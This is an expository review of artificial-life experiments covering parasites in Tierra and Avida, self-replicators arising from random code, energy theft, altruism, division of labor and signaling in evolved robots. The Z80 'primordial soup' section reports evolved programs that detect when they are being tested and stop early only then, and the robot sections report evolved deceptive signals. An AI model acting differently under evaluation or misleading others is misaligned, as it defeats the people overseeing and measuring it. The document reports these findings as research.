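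Ray called these organisms social and attributed their success to the high relatedness in the population. Their advantage seems to have been their smaller size, since the arrangement worked with labels of three instructions instead of four, and the organisms were 24 percent smaller than the ancestor. Relatedness matters here because relatives have matching code, but this is a weak test of Hamilton's rule. The neighbor gives up nothing by having a label at its end, so there is no direct loss for relatedness to outweigh.

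Finally, cheaters only 27 instructions long invaded. They lay between two cooperating neighbors and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

The whole sequence took about a billion instructions. Ray let other runs go on much longer, and those that favored small organisms eventually stopped improving. He didn't report how many runs went through every stage, so we don't know how often this arms race happens in Tierra. To test how parasites affect diversity, he put 20 sizes of host together with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

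### Which design choices made parasitism possible

Tierra's design made parasites easy to evolve, though nobody programmed them in. Taylor and Hallam point out in *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs* that a jump in Tierra can land in a neighbor's code as easily as in the organism's own. An organism can therefore become a parasite just by losing its own copy procedure, because its search for that procedure's label can then find a match in a neighbor's code. The programmer Jakob Skipper found parasites in a similar system, Computer Zoo, and also concluded that they depended on being able to run another organism's code.

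Selection for losing code is also unusually strong in Tierra. Taylor and Hallam note that every organism gets processor time automatically, the reaper largely determines how long it lives, and global settings determine how accurately it copies. An organism can improve almost only by reproducing faster, and in runs that favor small size, the simplest way to do that is to become shorter. In Taylor and Hallam's own system, Cosmos, organisms had to collect and store energy and couldn't run each other's code. They expected organisms might evolve to prey on each other's energy stores instead.

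Parasites also arise in Stringmol, a world with a quite different design (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021, *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*). Programs in Stringmol copy whatever program they bind to, never themselves. A parasite is a program that can bind and be copied but can't copy others. Short parasites appeared almost at once, and when any program could meet any other, they soon drove the population extinct. On a grid, where programs met only their neighbors, 12 of 20 populations still died out. The other eight lasted the full two million time steps.

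In the run that the researchers analyzed most closely, the replicators evolved to copy more slowly. Before copying its partner, a replicator first overwrote itself with its own code, which changed nothing but took time. This delay reduced the advantage parasites had from being shorter. For example, if copying takes one step per instruction, a parasite with 20 instructions is copied three times as fast as a replicator with 60. If the replicator doing the copying first spends 60 steps on itself, the times become 80 and 120 steps, and the parasite is copied only one and a half times as fast. Later replicators also checked whether a partner resembled them and did not copy parasites. Parasites had nearly vanished by 1.5 million steps, but they were back by the end of the run.

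Parasitism in these worlds therefore requires that one organism's copying code can copy another organism, but it doesn't require Tierra's labels. In Stringmol, parasites threatened the populations, but they also caused more complicated replicators to evolve in the populations that survived. Earlier controlled experiments in Avida had also suggested that parasites can lead to more complex organisms.

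### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Stringmol started with a replicator written by hand, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random code. Its main world held 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and two of these copied a byte. In each round, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program, and cut it in half again. Code in either half could overwrite the other half. No rule rewarded copying, but a program reproduced whenever it wrote itself over its partner.

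Self-copying programs took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over only 3 in 1,000, so such programs must rarely have been present at the start. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs rewrote each other and themselves.

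In 2024 the researchers could detect a replicator only after it had filled the population with copies. In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same team at Google, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that recognizes a single replicator. In the interacting population, the first one appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. Drawing random programs took 29 million. But when the researchers gave each byte an even chance of being an instruction, random drawing needed only 450,000, and adding one useful byte value to the instructions reduced this to 94,000. Mutating programs gradually was also faster than the interacting population when the new bytes came from either of these two mixes, although at the lowest mutation rate this was true only of the second.

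Replicators need interaction to spread, but interaction is not an especially good way to find them, which changes the earlier conclusion. When the researchers canceled all but the simplest combinations of copied code, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every population within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and in a variant of SUBLEQ it was 25. No replicator arose in either version, even after billions of executions, though those they seeded by hand did spread.

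Replication can also evolve together with other abilities. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a formula to calculate. Each program was 32 bytes of code for the Z80, a 1970s processor that the researchers simulated. In each round, a program that failed this test had a 30 percent chance of meeting a partner, while one that passed had a chance of up to 100 percent. A program that passed still had to copy itself during the meeting.

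The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used a block-copy instruction that needed only a few bytes. They tolerated mutations better and would have taken over even without tasks, but tasks sped up the change because the compact replicators had space for a solution. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. Programs with this loop took over consistently only when there were tasks to solve.

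Some programs also evolved to behave differently during the test. The researchers had made meetings less likely for programs that took many steps to solve their task. The test input was stored in a place that always held zero during meetings but usually held another value during tests. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check this value and stop early only during tests. They used fewer steps in the test and still copied themselves in meetings.

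In completely separate grids, programs solved only the simplest type of formula. When 5 percent of meetings could be with a program from any grid, solutions to easy tasks spread and became starting points for harder ones. Programs solved more of the hard tasks when the simulation copied them than when they had to evolve their own means of reproduction.

### A world where stealing wastes energy

Programs in these worlds can also rob each other, as those in Taylor and Hallam's Cosmos might have. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made theft a single instruction and found that it stayed rare. Their population was 16,384 random 32-byte Z80 programs, paired either at random or with neighbors on a grid. Each program received 24 units of energy per round, could store up to 255, and used 1 unit for each operation. The two programs in a pair ran at the same time, and the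 one with more energy was more likely to run the next instruction. To reproduce, a program had to overwrite its partner, which took as few as 11 operations.

The STEAL instruction takes energy from the partner but wastes 20 percent of it. For a theft of 16, the thief gains 12.8 and 3.2 is lost. A program that doesn't steal, paired with another that doesn't, receives 24 and spends 11 on copying, for a gain of 13. The other results follow by adding what a program steals and subtracting what it loses:

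| Change in a program's energy | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| It steals | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 − 16 + 12.8 = 9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Stealing adds 12.8 to a program's gain whatever its partner does, but two thieves gain 9.8 each, while two programs that don't steal gain 13 each. Game models predict that thieves take over when partners are random and programs have no memory. But Jha and colleagues found that stealing stayed rare even when pairing was random, whether they fixed the size of a theft or let programs control it.

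Part of their explanation is that energy isn't the same as offspring. A thief still has to finish copying itself before the pair runs out of energy. In a simplified model, a thief that steals with every operation uses up 1 unit for the operation and 20 percent of each theft. It fails if

2 × 24 < 11 × (1 + 0.2 × theft).

For thefts of 16, the right side is 46.2, so the 48 units the pair receives are just enough. For thefts of 32, the right side is 81.4, and the thief runs out before it finishes. The formula is rough, because 11 thefts of 16 add up to 176 units and the partner may have only 24 to take.

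Programs that don't steal also build up reserves. At 13 units per successful meeting, a program that starts with 24 reaches the maximum of 255 after 18 meetings. If it then meets a program with 24 units, it has a 91 percent chance of running the next instruction, so it may overwrite a thief before the thief has finished. In one meeting recorded step by step, a thief stole twice and ended up with more energy than its partner. But the partner had already overwritten the first theft instruction, and it then replaced the thief's code with its own.

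### Testing other explanations

Mutations might have kept thieves rare by breaking the STEAL instruction. Jha and colleagues therefore ran populations without mutation, seeding random code with 1 percent working replicators and 1 percent STEAL instructions. Thieves still stayed below 20 percent of the population. They also did much worse with thefts of 32 than with thefts of 16, as the formula predicts.

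The inefficiency of stealing doesn't explain the result on its own. The researchers varied the share of stolen energy that a thief keeps from 25 to 95 percent and the size of a theft from 4 to 64, and shortened STEAL to one byte so that it would evolve more easily. Thieves averaged 17 to 21 percent of the population at every level of efficiency, with no clear trend. These runs are also evidence against running out of energy as a general explanation. With thefts of 64, the formula predicts that thieves fail at three of the four levels of efficiency, but they averaged 30 percent of the population, more than at most smaller sizes.

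The researchers' explanation is that programs could evolve how they reproduce as well as whether they steal. They tested the idea in a simpler model with 1,000 agents that always cooperated or always defected. In each pair, the agent with more energy was more likely to replace the other with a copy of itself. Defectors took over when the model compared energy after the game, because the energy they had just gained helped them reproduce. Cooperators took over when it compared energy before the game. When agents could inherit different versions of this rule, cooperators took over as long as two defectors didn't gain energy from each other. As in the earlier models of players on networks, the order of events can decide whether cooperation survives. But the model doesn't show that the Z80 programs evolved such a rule, and the researchers leave open why the programs didn't evolve the order that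 favors thieves.

Programs did evolve to steal in a variant of the world, but small changes to the rules determined whether stealing spread. To test whether theft had been rare only because the environment made it useless, Jha and colleagues added a SHARE instruction, which gives away energy without loss, and stopped giving free energy to programs with more than 128 units. On a grid, they compared two rules for which program in each pair ran first. When the choice was random, stealing and sharing remained rare or brought little benefit. When the program with more energy always ran first, both became more common, and with thefts fixed at 16, a large part of the population stole. In another version, the energy for the operation came from the program whose memory was being used, and sharing spread instead.

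### Uneven energy and shared tasks

When Jha and colleagues supplied energy evenly, stealing stayed rare whether programs paired at random or met only their neighbors, though meeting neighbors led to more complex programs. When some locations got more energy than others, random pairing no longer worked well, and those populations remained simple and low in energy. Populations in which programs met only their neighbors evolved more complex replicators and kept much more energy. Efficient replicators appeared in the rich areas and later spread to the poorer ones.

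The researchers also let programs earn energy by doing arithmetic. A program could solve a solo task by adding a fixed number to its own input, or a joint task by adding its partner's input to its own. Each program earned 144 units if both solved the joint task and 120 if both solved the solo task. If one solved the solo task while its partner solved the joint one, the first earned 168 and the partner earned 48. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the programs mostly solved the joint task, and did so more often when they met only neighbors. This cooperation depended on easy access to the partner's input. When programs had to evolve their own way of passing inputs on, joint solutions became much rarer.

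Jha and colleagues call programs "cooperative" if they don't steal while they copy themselves, but point out that these programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners. They count this as cooperation because the energy a program leaves behind remains available to its partner. In their formal model, however, the copy that replaces the partner inherits the partner's remaining energy. A successful replicator that steals 16 units therefore gains 12.8 and leaves its own offspring with 16 fewer. Stealing benefits such a program only if the extra energy helps it to overwrite its partner first.

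## Controlled experiments with digital organisms

Ray tested how parasites affect diversity in Tierra by comparing one population that had parasites with one that didn't, so he couldn't rule out luck. Avida, the other well-known world of digital organisms, made it routine to start dozens of identical populations, change one factor, and count how often each outcome occurred.

### How Avida works

Organisms in Avida copy themselves as those in Tierra do, but each has a separate memory and can't run another's code, so parasites of Ray's kind can't arise. The offspring goes into a nearby cell of a grid, or a random one if the experimenter chooses, and replaces any organism already there. Researchers count time in updates, and an average organism executes 30 instructions per update.

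Organisms can earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on binary numbers that the system supplies. The usual set has nine functions, but the organisms have only one logic instruction, NAND, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build the other eight functions from NAND, and the minimum number of NANDs a function takes is an objective measure of its complexity. Applying NAND to two copies of the same number reverses every bit, which is the function NOT. NAND followed by NOT gives AND, and OR takes three NANDs. The hardest function, EQU, returns 1 wherever the two numbers agree. It takes five NANDs, and the shortest program for it needs nearly 20 instructions that work together.

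Each run uses a different sequence of random numbers, and a researcher can repeat a run exactly by reusing its sequence. The system records every organism's ancestry. Researchers can also delete an instruction from a genome to find out what it did, or remove all the parasites halfway through a run.

Many runs with controls can show how often something happens and what it depends on, while a single open run can show only that it is possible. In one experiment described below, EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without. If parasites made no difference, the chance of all 17 being populations with parasites would be less than one in 600,000. The drawback is that the experimenter usually decides in advance how organisms can affect each other.

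### Hosts and parasites

Zaman and colleagues added parasites to Avida in 2011. Each parasite lives inside a host and uses the host's processor time. It can infect a host only if they share at least one logic function that both perform. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (2021) compares this requirement to the way some viruses enter bacteria through particular proteins on the outer membrane.

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested whether parasites lead to more complex hosts. A host had to perform at least one logic function to get the resources to reproduce, and harder functions brought no more resources than easy ones. A parasite took 80 percent of its host's processor time. Hosts and parasites both started out able to perform only the function NOT, and runs lasted 500,000 updates, or about 8,000 generations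 at the first host's rate of reproduction. The researchers measured a host's complexity by the most complex function it could perform.

| Treatment | What the hosts faced | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| No parasites (50 runs) | Only other hosts | Rose slowly; EQU never evolved |
| Coevolution (50 runs) | Parasites that evolved along with them | Rose fastest and highest; EQU evolved in 17 runs |
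| Cure | Evolving parasites, removed halfway through | Between the first two |
| Freeze (49 runs) | A fixed mix of parasites saved from the middle of a coevolution run | Between the first two |
| Replay | The changing mix of parasites recorded during a coevolution run | Between the first two |
| Challenge (56 runs) | One parasite type at a time | About the same as without parasites |

The replay treatment separates the effect of coevolution from that of a changing environment. The parasites changed over time as they had in the original run, but they didn't respond to the new hosts. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but much less complex than hosts that coevolved with them. However, the parasites died out in 30 replay runs, compared with 12 coevolution runs, so some of the difference in complexity may come from the hosts having spent less time with parasites.

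An arms race in which each side outdoes the other's latest adaptation doesn't explain why complexity kept rising. A harder function doesn't protect a host from a parasite that also performs it, and hosts could have alternated between two easy functions forever. In most runs, the first new function to evolve was NAND, which is as easy as NOT.

Zaman and colleagues found that individual parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. Parasites could therefore still infect types of host that had become rare, and a host that went back to an abandoned function didn't escape them. The functions that hosts hadn't yet tried were mostly harder. The challenge treatment supports this explanation. The researchers picked a single mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then a single mutant parasite that could infect this host, and repeated the cycle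 for 50 rounds. Hosts stayed simple in this treatment, which lacked a varied population of parasites that could infect hosts performing old functions.

In another set of runs, the first hosts could perform only EQU. Average complexity fell at first, as hosts escaped parasites by switching to easier functions, then leveled off about where it did in the runs that began with NOT. Parasites therefore raised the level at which complexity settled, but complexity still reached a plateau in an environment with only nine functions.

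Parasites also changed how hosts could evolve. Mutations that replaced one function with another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The simulation didn't reward this flexibility, but lineages that could switch quickly were more likely to survive.

According to *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution*, hosts that coevolved with parasites in the earlier experiments, from 2011, were significantly more diverse than other hosts over long periods, and remained so after the researchers switched off mutation. Parasites also increased the diversity that new mutations produced. The family trees from 2014 are consistent with this. The last common ancestor of the hosts alive at the end had typically lived 70 percent of the way through runs without parasites, but only 3 percent of the way through runs with them, so separate lineages had survived alongside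 parasites for nearly the whole experiment. When Zaman later allowed many more functions and larger populations, diversity kept increasing without reaching a limit.

In *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with living organisms, a virus and the *E. coli* bacteria it infects. Avida's parasites are otherwise quite artificial, because the Avida researchers wrote the rule for infection and set how much infection harmed the host. The response to these conditions evolved.

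In 1990, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis used coevolution as an engineering tool to find short sorting networks, which in his experiment were fixed sequences of comparisons that put 16 numbers in order. Without coevolution, the best network needed 65 comparisons. Hillis then let the test cases evolve as well, and scored each set of tests by how many flaws it exposed in the networks. As networks evolved to handle one kind of case, tests of that kind scored badly and became rare, so the networks kept facing cases they got wrong. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best design known at the time. Hillis chose how both sides were scored, whereas parasites in Avida only had to reproduce.

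### When a symbiont harms or helps

A symbiont lives in a close, lasting association with another species, which it may harm or help. The parasites in these Avida experiments could only take processor time, so they couldn't evolve into helpful partners. In Tierra, mutually beneficial partnerships never evolved from scratch either, although two species that Ray wrote by hand, each with half of the copying code, did persist together.

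Whether a symbiont evolves to help or harm its host depends partly on how it reaches its next host. A symbiont that passes to its host's offspring leaves more descendants when the host reproduces well, while one that has to jump to unrelated hosts can gain by exploiting its current host. Anya Vostinar and Charles Ofria tested this in 2019 in a simpler simulation called Symbulation, in which symbionts could evolve anywhere between harm and help. As expected, transmission to the host's offspring favored helpful symbionts. But at intermediate rates of this transmission, keeping organisms next to their neighbors on a grid led to less help than mixing them, even though a grid protects cooperators in many game models.

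Partners can also help each other when one consumes the other's waste. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* describes a simulation by Rocabert and colleagues in which one type of organism fed on the supplied nutrient and gave off a toxic by-product, and a second type fed on the by-product. The two coexisted stably when nutrients arrived in batches, because the by-product built up between deliveries and the first type needed the second to remove it. When a constant flow washed the by-product away, the first type no longer needed the second and eventually outcompeted it.

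### Help for relatives and for markers

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2010), Clune, Goldsby and colleagues used Avida to test Hamilton's reasoning about whom an altruist should help. They gave organisms instructions for donating energy to a neighbor. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, and an organism could make up to 100 donations. Each experiment had 50 runs, and each run began with 3,600 identical organisms that never donated. Organisms reproduced in pairs, mixing their 100-instruction genomes.

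In the first experiment, organisms could donate to a parent or offspring, or to a random neighbor. With a cost of 5 and a benefit of 50, Hamilton's rule favors donating when relatedness is above 0.1, and parents and offspring are far above that. Donations to them rose almost to the maximum. But selection worked against donations to random neighbors, even though offspring usually landed near their parents. This is probably because neighbors also compete for the same cells. Such competition also canceled the advantage of helping in some of the models of players on networks.

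A parent doesn't always pass on the genes for helping, so kinship is an imprecise guide to which organisms carry them. The researchers added an instruction that let organisms donate only to neighbors whose genomes differed from their own by fewer than 15 mutations. Organisms then made about 90 donations of this kind on average and fewer than 10 to kin.

In theory, the most precise way to choose whom to help was a "green beard," a gene that produces a visible marker and also makes its owner help others with the marker. Clune and colleagues wrote an instruction that donated only to organisms that had used the same instruction at least once. It lost to donation by genetic similarity because an organism that donated once and then stopped still qualified for help, and so did better than one that kept giving. When the researchers raised the number of donations needed to qualify to 25, 50 and 100,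 organisms evolved to make about the required number and hardly any more, but at 100 the green beard beat donation by genetic similarity.

Donors to kin don't have this problem, and the researchers explain why with a thought experiment. Suppose one member of a family mutates and gives less. Only its close relatives help it, and its descendants gradually replace them because they receive more than they give. Those descendants are then left with neighbors who give equally little, and more generous families outcompete them. Cheating among kin therefore limits itself, as long as help stays within small families. Green-beard cheating has no such limit, because a cheater can draw help from everyone who has the marker.

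The green beard also succeeded when the marker showed how generous its owner was. In the last experiment, organisms donated only to others that gave exactly as many times as they did. A mutant that gave less immediately lost the help of everyone who gave more. Donations rose almost to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients differed by 53 mutations on average, compared with 14 when organisms donated to kin. The rule therefore sustained donations between organisms that were otherwise quite different.

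These organisms didn't have to evolve a way to recognize each other. Each donation instruction found a suitable recipient automatically, and the system determined an organism's marker by running it in a separate test environment before releasing it. The results show which kind of reliable information selection favors, but not whether reliable markers would evolve. An organism that behaved differently under test, as some in Avida have done, could have received a marker that overstated how much it would donate after release. Clune and colleagues also think it unlikely that a living organism would have a single gene whose mutations changed the marker, the amount of help and the choice of recipients all at once.

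*Suicidal selection* studied organisms in Avida that could evolve to destroy themselves for the benefit of nearby kin, with 30 runs of about 2,000 generations per treatment. Self-destruction can evolve through kin selection alone. If organisms with many genetic differences count as kin, cheaters that lack the gene for self-destruction can benefit from the deaths of others. If the definition is too strict, it excludes relatives that carry the gene but have other mutations, including useful ones.

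### Groups that divide the work

Organisms competed individually in the experiments on altruism, but experiments on the division of labor usually make whole groups compete as well. *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) describes two ways of doing this in Avida. In both, a group that wins a competition or completes a task replaces another group. The simulation either copies all of the successful group's members, which preserves the genetic differences between them, or founds the new group with a single organism, so that all members are clones.

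The first method let Goldsby test how much competition between groups contributed. Groups had a target number of different roles for their members to fill, from 2 to 20. Across 30 runs per treatment, groups generally evolved the required number. When Goldsby removed selection between groups, the average group didn't evolve multiple roles, and the best groups reached only seven. In another experiment, selection between groups produced groups with one leader and 24 followers, although only leaders received a bonus.

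Selection between groups also works on living animals. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for group size. After nine rounds, groups selected to be large averaged 178 beetles, and groups selected to be small averaged 20.

Selection for a group's output can produce a division of labor even if nobody specifies the roles. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) made digital organisms lose time whenever they switched from one logic function to another. Groups of clones competed to reproduce. As the delay grew, members specialized more. In some groups, members divided tasks by location, and in others they used messages. According to the BEACON Center, which studies evolution, a few organisms would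 solve simple functions and send the answers to another organism, which combined them to solve a harder one. When the delay was very long, members of many groups lost the ability to perform tasks on their own.

Clones also took on work that could kill them, but mostly late in life. Goldsby required each group to perform NOT 250 times and NAND 250 times before the group could reproduce, and gave one of the two tasks a 25 percent chance of killing the organism each time. Organisms evolved to do the dangerous task later, whichever it was. In 30 runs that began with organisms performing NOT first, making NOT dangerous reversed the order. Organisms performed NAND at an average age of 453 cycles and NOT at 750, and they usually reproduced in between. In one successful group, each organism performed NAND and copied itself, did both again, and then repeated NOT until it died. When neither task was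 dangerous, the ages didn't differ significantly.

### Cells that give up reproduction

The most extreme division of labor in a group is between members that reproduce and members that only work. In an animal, for example, only eggs and sperm can pass their genes to offspring. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (2014), Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues asked whether this arrangement can evolve because useful work damages genes.

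Their software was based on Avida. The world held 400 bodies, each of which grew from one cell to at most 25. Cells earned resources for the body by performing logic functions. Once a body had earned 500 units, the simulation picked one of its cells at random to found a new body, which replaced another. Performing any function except NOT could damage a cell's genome, because it gave every instruction in the genome a small chance of mutating. Cells could evolve to use an instruction that permanently excluded them and their descendants within the body from being picked.

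The researchers ran the experiment 30 times at each level of damage. Without damage, few cells gave up reproduction. When each instruction had a 0.075 percent chance of mutating, 72 percent of cells gave it up, and these cells performed 99 percent of the damaging work. On average, they performed damaging functions 64 times each, compared with 0.6 times for cells that could still found a new body. When the chance of mutation was ten or a hundred times higher, fewer cells gave up reproduction, because even a little work ruined a cell's genome.

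In all 30 runs at the 0.075 percent level, before cells gave up reproduction, some worked hard while others stayed nearly idle, which kept a few genomes intact. Later mutations excluded the hard-working cells from reproduction. To test whether the uneven division of work mattered, the researchers ran a control in which damage always went to the least damaged cell that could still reproduce. Uneven work no longer protected any genomes, and only 6 percent of cells gave up reproduction.

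Non-reproducing cells also let bodies perform functions that were otherwise too damaging. In a harsher environment, where some functions did more damage than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved non-reproducing cells, and 24 of those performed the most damaging function. When the researchers disabled the instruction for giving up reproduction, only 3 of 30 populations performed that function. But bodies from populations that had evolved non-reproducing cells aged faster. Late in life, they collected resources at 18 percent of their youthful rate, compared with 40 percent for bodies from populations that couldn't evolve such cells.

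A working cell that stays eligible to reproduce has an advantage over its neighbors because it might be picked to found the next body. Goldsby and colleagues added such defectors to the evolved populations by deleting the exclusion instruction from some cells in each body. Defectors became more common at first, then died out. A body founded by a defector consists of defectors, all of them damaged by work, and it passes the damage on to its offspring.

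The life cycle made this outcome much more likely. Each body began as a single cell, so its cells were close relatives, and it had at most 25 cells, so a defector had few divisions in which to multiply. The researchers imposed both conditions from the start. The experiments show that cells can evolve to give up reproduction under this life cycle, but not that the life cycle itself would evolve.

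## Evolved robots: signals, deception and sharing

In the Avida experiments on altruism, the software calculated each organism's marker, so organisms didn't have to evolve an honest signal. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied what happens when a signal has no fixed meaning and nothing guarantees its accuracy. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, they gave simulated robots a blue light and let evolution determine when the robots turned it on and how they reacted to it.

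### The arena

Colonies of ten robots searched for food in a square arena three meters wide. Food and poison stood near opposite corners, and both gave off the same red light, which robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was gray for food and black for poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each colony had ten one-minute trials.

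Turning on the blue light carried no direct penalty. But only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away from the food, so a robot whose light attracted others could lose its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs encoded what the robot saw and whether it had touched food or poison. Two of its three outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third switched the light on or off. Thirty genes set the strengths of the connections between inputs and outputs, and those strengths stayed the same throughout a robot's life. The first generation had random genes, so its robots moved and flashed arbitrarily.

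Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers used a detailed physics simulation because breeding so many real robots was impractical. When they loaded evolved genomes into real robots at the end, the robots behaved as the simulated ones had.

### When signals helped and when they misled

Floreano and colleagues varied relatedness and the level of selection. A colony consisted either of ten clones (relatedness 1) or of ten robots grouped at random (relatedness 0). The parents of the next generation were either the 200 best individual robots out of 1,000 or all 200 robots from the 20 best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations with 20 separate populations, then repeated the runs with the blue lights disabled to test whether signaling made a difference.

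| | Selection of individuals | Selection of colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Useful signals; performance rose | Useful signals; performance rose |
| Unrelated robots | Misleading signals; performance fell | Useful signals; performance rose |

Either condition was therefore enough for useful signals to evolve. If a clone loses its place at the food to another clone, the robot that replaces it carries the same genes. Under colony selection, a robot leaves offspring only if its whole colony does well. The two conditions worked best together. Unrelated robots under colony selection had the lowest scores when the lights were disabled, probably because poor foragers reproduced whenever they belonged to a good colony.

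Clones under colony selection evolved two signaling systems. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up mainly near the food and drove toward blue light. In the other eight, they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Populations that signaled food scored 259.6 on average, and those that signaled poison scored 197.0. Floreano and colleagues think food signals worked better because a robot can keep signaling while it feeds. The blue light also remains visible when feeding robots block the food's red light.

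Even so, none of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations. Suppose robots avoid blue light because it marks poison. A mutation that makes them light up near the food would drive other robots away from it, and a mutation that makes them approach blue light would lead them to the poison. Switching systems would require both changes at once, because selection removes either one when it appears alone.

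The more a population used its signal, the harder it was for it to switch to another. Among populations that signaled poison, clones under colony selection lit up 82.3 percent of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18.3 percent for clones under individual selection and 24.0 percent for unrelated robots under colony selection. In the last 200 generations, three populations of individually selected clones and one population of unrelated robots under colony selection switched from signaling poison to signaling food.

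When selection acted on unrelated individuals, robots in all 20 populations tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of the populations, robots were still attracted to blue light. The deceptive signals drew other robots to the wrong place and left more room at the food for the sender. Colonies did worse than similar colonies without lights. It is less obvious why robots kept approaching a light that misled them.

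### How an accidental cue became a signal

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked for the answer in the early generations. They again used unrelated robots under individual selection, but first made every robot light up at random half of the time. By the third generation, robots had evolved to find the food and stay there, so the blue light was strongest near it. After generation 9, robots were attracted to blue light. At this stage the light was an accidental cue to the food's location, since no robot had evolved to reveal it.

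To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue light they contained. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on. If these shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the uncertainty about where the food is equals

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄),

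and the information in the light is

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4.

This index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same brightness rank. For example, the index is 0.12 if the food is in the brightest quarter 52 percent of the time and in each of the others 16 percent of the time.

In the main experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. Information rose at first, as it had when robots flashed at random, and peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. By then robots were crowding around the food, and those that lit up there attracted competitors. Selection therefore favored robots that stayed dark at the food, and information fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and almost always less likely than elsewhere in the arena.

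But the light never became completely uninformative, and robots were still slightly attracted to it in generation 500. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. As the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, so a robot loses less by lighting up at the food. Selection against lighting up there weakens until it only balances the new mutations that bring the behavior back.

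The evidence for this feedback is suggestive but not strong. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. When the researchers lowered the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment, robots lit up near the food 8 percent of the time instead of 12 percent. But the light still revealed as much about where the food was, because the robots had also become better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

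Weak selection left a varied population. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. About a third of the robots avoided blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

### Did the robots learn to lie?

The robot population changed through selection. Each robot's connections stayed fixed during its life, so no individual robot learned anything. Press reports that the robots had "learned to lie" were wrong on this point.

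Most of the robots in the 2009 experiment stayed dark at the food. "Lie" is also a poor description of this, because staying dark withholds information without giving false information. Lighting up elsewhere while others still approach blue light does mislead them, but the robots could not represent what another robot believed. Their inputs connected directly to their outputs, and their only memory was a trace of contact with food or poison, which in the 2007 design faded by half in about 0.7 seconds.

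The same kind of robot also evolved useful signals in three of the four original treatments. Whether it did depended on which robots lived together and how the researchers chose the parents of the next generation.

### Between clones and strangers

Few animal groups consist entirely of clones or entirely of strangers. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) therefore tested five levels of relatedness (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1), with 30 populations at each. Groups now had eight robots, the food had room for six, and selection always acted on individuals.

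The researchers produced the intermediate levels of relatedness by mixing clones. In one treatment, a group had six copies of one robot and two robots unrelated to them and to each other. The group's average relatedness is the chance that two members picked at random are clones, which is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 0.54. Robots couldn't direct signals at particular members, so only the average should matter.

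Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose, with a correlation of 0.58. Robots lit up more often near the food and less often near the poison or elsewhere. Performance also improved up to a relatedness of 0.75, but full clones did no better. To check that signals were responsible, Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment with robots that couldn't see blue light. Relatedness then had no significant effect on performance. Among unrelated robots, those that could see the light did worse than those that couldn't.

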